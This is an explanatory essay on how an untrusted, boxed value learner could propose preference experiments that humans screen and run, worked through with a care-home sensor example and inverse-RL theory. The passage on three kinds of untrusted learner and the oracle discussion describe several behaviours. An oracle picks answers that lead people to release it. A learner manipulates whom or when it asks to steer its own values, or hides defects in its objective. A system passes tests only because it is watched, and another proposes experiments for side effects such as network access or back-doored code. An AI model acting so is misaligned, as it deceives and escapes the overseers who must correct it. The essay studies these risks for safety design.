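# Learning Human Preferences from Experiments That an Untrusted AI Proposes and Humans Run

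## The proposal, its parts and what "untrusted" means

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers wrote down. That evidence is often too limited to settle what they want. Everything people have said and done so far may fit two or three accounts of their preferences, and those accounts may have different implications for what the system should do next. One way to resolve this is to let the system propose experiments that would distinguish between the accounts, while humans decide which experiments to run, carry them out and report the results. The system stays confined and can affect the world only through what it writes. Most of the difficulty arises when nobody can vouch for the system's aims.

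No single person seems to have proposed the whole arrangement. In 2015 and 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on value learning and on machines that flag ambiguous cases. The idea of an AI that only answers questions has its own literature, including directly relevant papers from 2012 and 2017. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research cycle in which humans perform the experiments that an AI suggests.

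### Learning what people want

The usual reason for building a value learner is that nobody knows how to write the goal down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable system with the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Patching the instruction doesn't help much either. Soares takes up an old suggestion by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then having it bring about as many as possible. The cheapest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of little animatronic figures that look happy. If the designers insist on real humans, drugging them becomes attractive, and if they forbid drugs, the search moves on to the nearest route they forgot to close. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

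Soares's alternative is that programmers might train a system to recognise good outcomes, just as they can train one to recognise cats in videos even though nobody can write a rule for it by hand. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced his paper as the last of six that set out the institute's research agenda. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a similar view held by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

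A value learner usually represents what it learns as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Some authors write "utility function" instead, and the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* says the difference doesn't matter as long as the function can depend on the whole history of events. Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known method for finding a reward function, looks at a person's actions and infers a reward function that would make them sensible.

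Most of the theory assumes that the learner updates in the Bayesian way. It holds a set of candidate reward functions, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities when an observation comes in. For a candidate h and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the observation, and P(o | h) is how likely the observation would be if h were true. If a learner gives each of two readings a probability of one half, and then hears an answer that is three times as likely under the first reading as under the second, its probability for the first reading rises to three quarters.

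The rule has a consequence that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, puts to use for value learning. Take the new probability after each possible observation, weight it by how likely that observation is, and the sum equals the old probability:

P(h) = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o)

So a decisive question can move a learner's probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but before the answer arrives, the expected value of the new probability is still 0.5. This is called conservation of expected evidence. If a learner can predict which way the next answer will move its probability, it should already have updated in that direction.

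### When the evidence fits more than one reading

Machine-learning researchers often tell a parable about tanks, with details that vary by teller. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a version in which the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that its builders grew suspicious. They found that the pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, and that the network had learnt to measure brightness.

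Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects the gap in its pictures (no Soviet tanks under cloud) and asks the user about it. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification, a name taken from Soares and Fallenstein's earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. Soares and Fallenstein also call for the next step, generating queries that resemble the old training data but differ along the neglected dimension, and each such query is already a small experiment.

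Two existing techniques come close. An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and asks for labels that would rule some of them out. Here, if the user labels a sunny picture of an American tank "American", that rules out the brightness hypothesis. The other technique is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner classifies a case only when all its surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol that means "ambiguous", and a human supplies the answer. Under certain conditions it makes no critical errors and asks for help only a limited number of times. But efficient versions exist only for simple families of hypotheses, and human preferences are unlikely to be one.

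Asking questions also doesn't help if the learner has settled on the wrong concept beforehand. *Inductive ambiguity*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how the tank classifier could use its queries to locate the boundary of the wrong concept precisely. It shows the user blank fields of medium brightness, and the user, who doesn't know what is going on, says "not a tank" to each one. The classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count as tanks.

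With preferences the gaps may be harder to see. Soares imagines a training set full of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. It may well contain no animatronics, because their low rating would seem too obvious to include. A learner could also raise many ambiguities that nobody cares about. In Soares's example, it spends a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and asks whether the happy-looking things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Observing people for longer doesn't solve the problem. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objected that many goals are consistent with any set of actions, and that someone who looked inside the brain would still have to interpret what is there.

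Preference ambiguity means that two or more accounts of what people want fit all the evidence so far but recommend different actions. The running example is an invented care service for older people, which must learn whether its residents want continuous monitoring, meaning sensors in their rooms that alert staff at any hour. Residents have said that they want to feel safe. That fits equally well with wanting monitoring and with wanting staff who come quickly when called and otherwise leave people alone. The value learner and the managers both start with a probability of 0.3 that residents want the monitoring. The managers will install it if that probability reaches 0.5, and not otherwise.

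### The box and the loop

A boxed AI, or oracle, is an AI whose only permitted effect on the world is the answers it gives. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define it as an AI that doesn't act except by answering questions. If the care service puts its value learner in such a box, the work goes round in a loop:

1. The learner compares its candidate reward functions with the evidence and finds some that fit about equally well but disagree about what to do. In the care service these are "residents want monitoring" and "residents want to be left alone until they call".
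2. It proposes an experiment whose outcome the rival readings predict differently. "Experiment" has a wide meaning here and covers anything from one question at breakfast to a trial that lasts for months.
3. Humans screen the proposal. They may approve it, change it or refuse it.
4. Humans run whatever they have approved and record what happens.
5. They report the result. The learner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and, if more than one reading is still in play, starts again.

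The managers also read the result, and their probability determines whether the sensors are installed. Each experiment therefore has two audiences, and a badly chosen experiment can mislead either.

Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same cycle for science in general, as one use of the "Scientist AI", a system they want to build without goals of its own. The AI uses data to maintain a probability distribution over rival theories, and from that it samples experiments that would probably reduce the uncertainty. Humans perform or simulate the experiments, which yields new data. For the screening step, Bengio and colleagues add an AI guardrail that blocks dangerous or unethical proposals. Preferences fit this scheme because what a resident wants is also a hidden fact that would explain what the resident says and does.

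The proposal is attractive because the AI never acts. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might be content with a plan to rent some computers but appalled by one to spread robotic laboratories across the biosphere to run experiments faster. Under the proposal, the AI could only submit the second plan in writing, and a person could refuse it.

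The worry is that humans act on its behalf. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant the designers a perfect box and point out that a problem remains: "the AI can affect the world through its answers." Their model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list would eventually lead people to release it, and release brings it the highest possible reward. Any sufficiently intelligent oracle in that position picks that output. They assume such an output exists and don't try to estimate how hard it would be to find, on the grounds that a design which is safe in the worst case is safe in the easier ones too. (They go on to offer two designs, one that earns its reward only from answers nobody reads and one that can choose only from a short list of safe answers.)

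A proposal for an experiment seems more exposed to this problem than most answers, because people are meant to carry it out, often on other people, whereas a forecast may not change what anyone does. Forbidding the learner to influence anyone wouldn't work because, as Soares notes, any question it asks its operators in order to resolve an ambiguity affects them somehow. *Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and later work is no more optimistic. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats that isolation guarantees little if the oracle's aims differ from its users', and adds that advice can change the outcome it concerns.

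### Three kinds of untrusted learner

Calling a learner untrusted means only that its users don't assume it shares their aims. The term covers several quite different machines, and a precaution that works on one may have no effect on another.

An honest but mistaken learner aims only to get the answer right but gets it wrong. The most likely cause is that the truth isn't among its hypotheses. KWIK learning gives useful guarantees only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and a variant that relaxes this requirement can need an exponentially large number of labels. Suppose the residents want sensors in the corridors at night and nowhere else. A learner that considers only "monitoring" and "no monitoring" can run sound experiments and still grow confident in a false answer. The learner can also be wrong because the world changes. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets repainting their tanks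 to look American once they hear about the classifier, and residents might behave differently once they know what the staff are trying to learn. This learner has no reason to hide anything, and if a nurse points out the missing option, the designers can add it.

A learner has a stake in the result if learning one thing rather than another makes it do better by its own standards. Armstrong's example is an agent that can't decide whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a probability of 0.5, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks them. If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and take the easier option of causing three deaths, which score 1.5 at half value each. So it doesn't ask. If the options had been three cakes or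 one death, the same agent would have gone to great lengths to get somebody to say "cake".

The agent's mistake is to keep its values at fifty-fifty when it already knows what the answer would be, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Designers can build in this mistake without noticing. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* describes a milder form, in which an AI that takes instructions expects to succeed more often when they are easy, and so by default has a reason to make them easy. In the care service, a learner scored on satisfying whatever preference it ends up attributing to the residents might find "wants monitoring" much easier to satisfy than the alternative. Armstrong lists some ways it could arrive at that answer without lying: it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question ambiguously. Taylor and colleagues add that such a system has an incentive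 to conceal defects in its objective, since operators who found them would change it.

A learner with an unrelated aim doesn't care what the residents want. It may want more computing power or a way to escape its confinement, and it values an experiment for its side effects. A trial of networked sensors, for example, puts new devices and a new connection into the building whatever the residents think of them. Bengio and colleagues warn against asking this sort of untrusted AI agent to help design safe superintelligence, because it might propose code with back doors that nobody can detect. Good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that a learner has no such aim. Soares observes that a system may well pass every test if it knows that its operators are watching and disapprove of its preferences, because passing is its only way out of the testing environment. Such a learner may also propose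 good experiments, since managers are more likely to approve a trial that would settle the monitoring question than one that wouldn't.

The people who screen proposals will often not know which kind of learner they have, and different kinds might submit the same proposal, word for word. For example, any of them might propose a month's trial of sensors in the rooms of residents who volunteer. An honest learner could suggest the trial because it is cheap and easy to stop. A learner that scores better if the service adopts monitoring could suggest it because volunteers are more likely than other residents to enjoy it. A learner whose goal is the network connection could suggest it because the trial provides that connection on the first day.

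## Which ambiguities an experiment can settle

Some rival accounts of what people want predict the same behavior in everyday life but different behavior when someone changes the surroundings, so an experiment can distinguish them. Others predict the same result for every possible experiment, so no experiment will give the learner a reason to prefer one over another.

### Why watching leaves preferences open

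Inverse reinforcement learning describes a person's situation as a set of states (a resident is alone, a nurse is in the room), a set of actions (press the call button, do nothing) and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Together, these make up the environment. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The basic method assumes that people follow the policy that collects the most reward over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1.

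Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions make a given policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. So the condition means that taking a different action for one step never leads to a higher long-run value.

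Many reward functions usually meet this condition, and R = 0 always does because it makes the left side zero. If nothing gives a person any reward, all policies are equally good for them, so whatever they do is optimal. A learner judged only on fit could therefore conclude that the residents don't care about anything. Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit by using a rule of thumb, which gives an answer but adds no evidence. The rule favors reward functions that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that give most states no reward.

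Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice in any environment. In Amin and Singh's example, a person values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rewriting these values as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 only changes the scale, so there is no need for an experiment to distinguish the two versions.

Shaping is harder to dismiss. Take any function h that gives each state a number. Whenever the person acts, add γ times the expected h of the next state to the reward, and subtract the h of the state they are leaving:

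r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The person loses on leaving a state whatever they gained on entering it, so the best policy stays the same. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) stress that this holds only while the environment does not change.

A resident of the care service shows why that matters. Suppose an hour with a nurse is worth 1 to her, the effort of pressing the call button is worth −0.1, and γ is 0.9. Pressing is then worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Let h be 1 when the nurse is there and 0 when the resident is alone. The shaped reward function gives the nurse's company no value and assigns 0.8 to pressing the button. As long as a press brings a nurse for an hour, the original and shaped reward functions predict the same behaviour. If the staff disconnect the button and tell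 her so, she stops pressing it under the original function but keeps pressing it under the shaped one. Installing sensors would also change how a resident gets help, so the managers can't treat this as a difference in units.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that observing more behaviour in a single environment can't help an estimator distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because they give the data the same distribution. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given policy, assuming people choose better options more often but not always. For any choice of long-run state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The paper then narrows the set by assuming that the true reward function has a simple structure. *Fast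 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions, and finds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for things that never happen.

### What choosing the surroundings adds

Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environment. Each observation fits a set of reward functions, and after several experiments only those that fit every observation remain. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. Moving the walls reveals that the agent does value y, and that it goes there instead of x if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

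They first consider an experimenter who can build any environment at all, and give a procedure with two stages.

1. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by knockout. She pairs up the states and lets the person, in either state of a pair, stay there or cross to the other. The choice shows which of the two they like at least as much. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.
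2. She then places every other state on a scale between those two. In each state the person can stay for certain or take a gamble that leads for good to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She adjusts α by repeated halving until the person is close to indifferent. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the reward of the state in between is 1 − α.

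The number of experiments grows only as the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to place all the others at once.

No care service could run the second stage, since it would have to offer residents real gambles between a pleasant evening and a night on the bathroom floor. Amin and Singh also call such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic, and they next study one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment whose least informative possible result would still rule out the most reward functions. They tested the rule on a grid of 100 squares with movable walls, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. When the learner could see the agent's whole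 policy, 25 mazes chosen by the rule reduced the largest error on any square to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. With only one maze, the lowest error they could get was above 5.

Even a full set of experiments cannot settle the choice of units or rule out the constant reward function, which fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the rewards remain ambiguous in a single environment, even if the person actively tries to teach the learner.

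Later work picks the environments where not knowing the true rewards would most hurt the learner's performance. For each candidate, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) finds the policy that does best on average given the learner's current beliefs, and works out how much worse it would do than the best policy for the true rewards. An expert then performs the task in the environment where that gap is largest. This avoids using demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that would never affect what anyone does. It also tends to avoid impossible environments, because no policy can do well in them and so the gap is small.

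In one maze, the expert heads for the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. Three chosen layouts, with two demonstrations in each, revealed all three goals and most of the lava. With a fixed layout, the learner saw only the nearest goal, and random layouts sometimes left the expert with no route. In a harder maze, rewards learnt from chosen layouts scored 71 in new layouts, against 53 for random ones and 52 for a single layout, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's. But on one simulated robot, random environments did about as well as chosen ones, so some of the benefit comes from variety alone.

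### Why doubtful cases reveal more

People's choices can also reveal more about their preferences when they don't know which option will turn out right. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfect test comes back negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision doesn't show how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller instead has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two differently will decide differently.

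In the model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision knowing only the probability q that "yes" is correct. A wrong "yes" incurs a loss of c, and a wrong "no" incurs a loss of 1 − c. The best rule is to say "yes" whenever q is at least c, so the value of q at which the person switches from "no" to "yes" reveals c.

Suppose a resident decides each evening whether to turn on a sensor. She risks a needless night of monitoring if she turns it on and an unnoticed fall if she leaves it off. She turns it on when the nurse puts the risk of a fall at 10 per cent and leaves it off at 5 per cent. Her c is therefore between 0.05 and 0.1, so she counts an unnoticed fall as 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless night of monitoring. Her choices on evenings when a fall was certain or impossible would not have shown this.

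Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions the learner needs. To get within ε of the true c with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the switching point. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, getting within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes 369 evenings. If the experimenter uses only evenings with a risk below 20 per cent, it takes 74. Without any uncertainty p_c is zero, and they prove that no method can then guarantee a useful estimate, however many decisions it sees.

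Laidlaw and Russell allow for some human error, such as a hurried doctor looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. The learner needs about as many decisions as before if it knows which information the doctor ignores, and considerably more if it has to work this out. It must still know the probabilities, and the person deciding must be minimising expected cost, which Laidlaw and Russell admit people may not do.

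The resident's beliefs also affect her choices. If she thinks that nurses exaggerate and privately halves their figures, her true c is half of what the learner infers. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns, and a complete record of behaviour supplies ten numbers. Researchers can sometimes assume one of the three and infer another. One study that Rawat and Rust cite inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the same uncertainty about beliefs and examines which actions an AI might still take when observers are unsure how it models the world.

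### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

All of these methods assume something about how people get from wishes to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can find out without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The learner can observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

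Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

A planner that ignores its owner's wishes may seem like a cheat, but the problem remains with planners that pay close attention to them. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

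(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst option available. Two such residents decide about a sensor:

| | Reward with sensor | Reward without sensor | Picks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, dislikes monitoring | −1 | +1 | the highest | declines |
| Anti-rational, likes monitoring | +1 | −1 | the lowest | declines |

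As an experiment, the managers now offer a fee discount for accepting the sensor. The discount is worth 3 to the rational resident, so accepting now gives her 2. She accepts, because refusing would give her only 1. For the anti-rational resident, the signs are reversed. The discount is worth −3, so accepting gives her −2. She also accepts, because that is worse than the −1 she would get by refusing. Asking the resident what she prefers doesn't help either, because answering is another action. Both accounts give each possible result the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

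Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is different from the one Amin and Singh solved. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the person's whole policy. An experiment can only reveal more of the policy, so observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

Preferring simple explanations does not let a learner rule out the anti-rational resident, even if that hypothesis seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove, for any reasonable programming language, that the anti-rational account needs little more than two extra minus signs, and that some useless accounts are among the simplest of all. Examples are that the resident wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. They also argue, but don't prove, that a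 sensible account is longer, because it must record details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour a wrong account over a sensible one.

### What the replies have to assume

People regularly infer what others want and often agree, so the task can't be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. A learner that had them could learn the rest from data. But people only partly share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about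 the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them.

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. The learner must then assume that people mostly know what they want and say so. This assumption is modest and often good, but not perfectly safe, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

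Psychology offers more detailed assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes earlier work in which modelling people's systematic errors led to better inferences about rewards than assuming perfect rationality. It also warns against treating a whole situation as unreliable, because that discards the answers of people who avoided the bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning how people plan from cases in which their rewards are already known. A researcher could pay people to play a game, study their mistakes and apply the resulting model elsewhere. This provides some evidence for the assumptions, but the researcher still has to assume that the players wanted the money and that people make the same sort of mistakes about privacy at home.

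A recent result shows how much such an assumption can matter. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates while an observer sees only the choices. The user misreads some outcomes. Suppose he recognises 80 per cent of successes and mistakes 10 per cent of failures for successes. An option that works 60 per cent of the time then seems to him to work 52 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). An unbiased user whose options really had these apparent success rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer cannot tell from the choices whether the user is biased.

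The observer can do better by intervening if the user has confirmation bias, meaning that he discounts failures more heavily the more confident he already is in an option. A long enough run of forced failures makes an unbiased user give up on the option, while a sufficiently confident biased user sticks with it. The test can fail if the user's misreading doesn't depend on what he believes. For example, a user who misses some successes but recognises every failure reacts to the run just as an unbiased user does. So the experiment works only because the researchers have assumed what form the bias takes. In the care service, forcing failures might mean deliberately leaving a resident's calls unanswered, which the managers should refuse to do.

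Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how an ordinary experiment relies on assumptions of this kind. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If she sees that Bob's cards are weaker and still calls, most people would conclude that she wants the money, and they would be right to, provided that she is trying to get what she wants.

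### Discovery, assumption and decision

The managers needn't worry much about the anti-rational resident. If they assume that residents broadly act on their wishes, experiments can settle a good deal. The managers could guarantee for a month that staff will come within two minutes of a call, and see whether residents still ask for sensors. If almost nobody does, the wish to feel safe was a wish for quick help. This trial needn't reveal anyone's full reward function. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances hold even when the rewards are partly unknown. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise looks only for rewards that lead to the same behaviour, though it finds that observing a single pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

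Other questions need a more specific assumption, and the answer is only as reliable as that assumption. We can infer how much worse a resident considers a fall than a night of monitoring only if we assume something about what she believes the risk to be. We need a model of how fear affects choices to tell whether a refusal reflects a love of privacy or an exaggerated fear of gadgets. Some questions may stay open even with a correct model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines the ambiguity that remains when a learner knows both a person's feedback and the beliefs behind it. For example, if residents never see where the sensor recordings go, their feedback may reveal nothing about how they would feel if they knew.

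Experiments also can't settle how someone ranks two options that they find incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who are forced to choose between such options. They may pick at random and later reverse their choice, and a learner will take them for irrational. A resident might find safety and privacy incomparable. Repeating the question a hundred times would only give the learner a precise estimate of how often the resident happens to pick each one. The managers can let residents answer "I can't say", but then they have to choose a default themselves.

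The same goes for a resident who refuses a sensor in March and is glad to have it in May, after a month's trial. She may have discovered what she already wanted, or the trial may have changed what she wants. The managers couldn't work out which answer to follow even from a complete record of her behaviour. If they leave the choice to the learner, it will depend on what the learner assumes about how people make mistakes, so they should ask to see that assumption before they approve the trial.

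## How the learner chooses the next experiment

The managers of the care service have time for only a few experiments, so the learner should propose the most useful ones first. The standard way to compare experiments is by expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley defined in 1956. It is the learner's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty remaining after the result.

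### Counting the bits

Entropy measures the uncertainty. If there are two readings and one of them has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when the two readings are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The learner gives "residents want monitoring" a probability of 0.3, so the entropy is 0.88 bits, and an experiment on this question can yield at most that much information on average.

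Let θ stand for what the residents want and y for the result of an experiment x. Then

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where E is an average over the possible results, each weighted by how likely the learner thinks it is. The learner can work this out before anyone runs anything, because it needs only its own predictions.

Suppose it can propose either a questionnaire that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time or a trial of the sensors that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

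| | Questionnaire | Trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the result is "yes, they want monitoring" | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Learner's probability after "yes" | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Learner's probability after "no" | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Average uncertainty left, in bits | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The trial brings more than four times as much information, though it still leaves about half of the original uncertainty.

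In the table, a "yes" on the questionnaire raises the learner's entropy from 0.88 bits to 1, because it moves the learner's probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) distinguishes the information from one particular result from the average over all possible results. The information from one result can be negative, as it is here, but the average can't be if the learner's predictions are right, so the learner should use the average to choose experiments.

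The same formula has another form that is often easier to use:

EIG(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

The gain from an experiment is how unpredictable its result is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew what the residents want. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing a language model's questions, gives the example of asking people about ice cream to learn their taste in films. Nobody can predict the answers, so the first term is large. But knowing someone's taste in films doesn't help to predict their answers about ice cream, so the second term is just as large and the gain is zero.

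### What the managers need to know

The managers want to make the right decision about the sensors, and bits are only a means to that. The alternative criterion is the value of information, which M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use to decide what an AI assistant should ask. For a decision d whose benefit is U(d), it is

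V(x) = E[max_d E(U(d) | y)] − max_d E(U(d))

In words, it is how well the best decision does on average after the result, minus how well the best decision does now.

Suppose that installing unwanted sensors is as bad as leaving out wanted ones, as a threshold of 0.5 implies. If the managers run no experiment, they don't install, and they are wrong with probability 0.3. After the trial they are wrong with probability 0.1, so the trial prevents 20 mistakes in every 100 such decisions. After the questionnaire they are still wrong with probability 0.3, because a "no" doesn't change their decision and a "yes" raises the probability that the sensors are wanted to exactly 0.5, where installing and not installing are equally likely to be wrong. The questionnaire therefore provides 0.10 bits of information but doesn't improve the decision.

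The example no longer seems to favour the value of information if the managers can use the questionnaire twice, with independent errors. Two "yes" answers bring the probability to 0.7, and the managers' chance of a mistake falls to about 0.22. A learner that considered only the next experiment's effect on the decision would never propose the first questionnaire. M R and colleagues mention earlier work on the same problem, in which some questions are useful mainly because their answers make a later question useful. Expected information gain assigns the first questionnaire some value, which is one good reason to use it as a stand-in for the value of information.

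Scoring experiments only by how much uncertainty they remove also rewards learning facts nobody needs. In an example from M R and colleagues, someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and either answer would remove some uncertainty. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, but the score doesn't take that into account.

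In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) explain how the two criteria are related. The experiment with the highest expected information gain is also the one that best supports a particular decision, in which the learner states a probability for each reading and receives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Expected information gain therefore suits a learner whose final output is its probabilities. Managers who must choose whether to install the sensors face a different decision, so a different experiment may be best for them.

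Both criteria also assume that whoever chooses the experiment will make the best use of the result. In the loop, the learner chooses the experiment, but the managers act on the result. Suppose the managers were a little too eager and installed sensors once the probability reached 0.4, and suppose the only available questionnaire was right 65 per cent of the time. A "yes" would raise the probability to 0.44, which is above their threshold, so they would do whatever the questionnaire said and be wrong 35 per cent of the time. Without the questionnaire they would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the extra information does harm because they act on it too readily.

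Iqbal and Rainforth prove when this can happen, for people whose decision depends only on their probabilities. More information never hurts on average if the expected loss from their decision, plotted against the probability they hold, is a concave curve, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Otherwise, some experiment will lead to a higher expected loss than a less informative one would. The eager managers' curve jumps upwards at 0.4, so it isn't concave.

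In one of their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a lot divided into 16 zones, destroying the units it tests, and a sceptical consumer then accepts or rejects the lot. The consumer suspects four of the zones and wants to be 80 per cent sure before accepting. A policy that maximised information about the lot had an average loss of 0.432. One that planned for the consumer's decision rule had a loss of 0.265 and sent 96 per cent of its first five inspections to the four suspect zones. A third policy, which stopped as soon as the manufacturer would have been convinced, did worse than inspecting at random (0.648 against 0.524) because the consumer almost never accepted. A proposer ought therefore to know how its readers decide, although that knowledge would also help it to steer them, as the theory of Bayesian persuasion describes.

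### Searching when nobody can list the experiments

With two experiments, the learner can score both and take the better one. But an experiment on the residents could be any question in any wording, or a trial of any length with any group, and nobody can list them all. Bengio and colleagues plan to train a neural network, the experiment generator, to write proposals for their Scientist AI. They also want to avoid a full calculation for every proposal, so they first train a second network to estimate the information gain from a description of the experiment. The training goes like this:

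1. The current version of the generator, set to explore widely, produces a candidate experiment. Say it is the trial of the sensors.
2. The Scientist AI draws a theory from its current beliefs. It draws "residents want monitoring" with probability 0.3 and the rival theory with probability 0.7.
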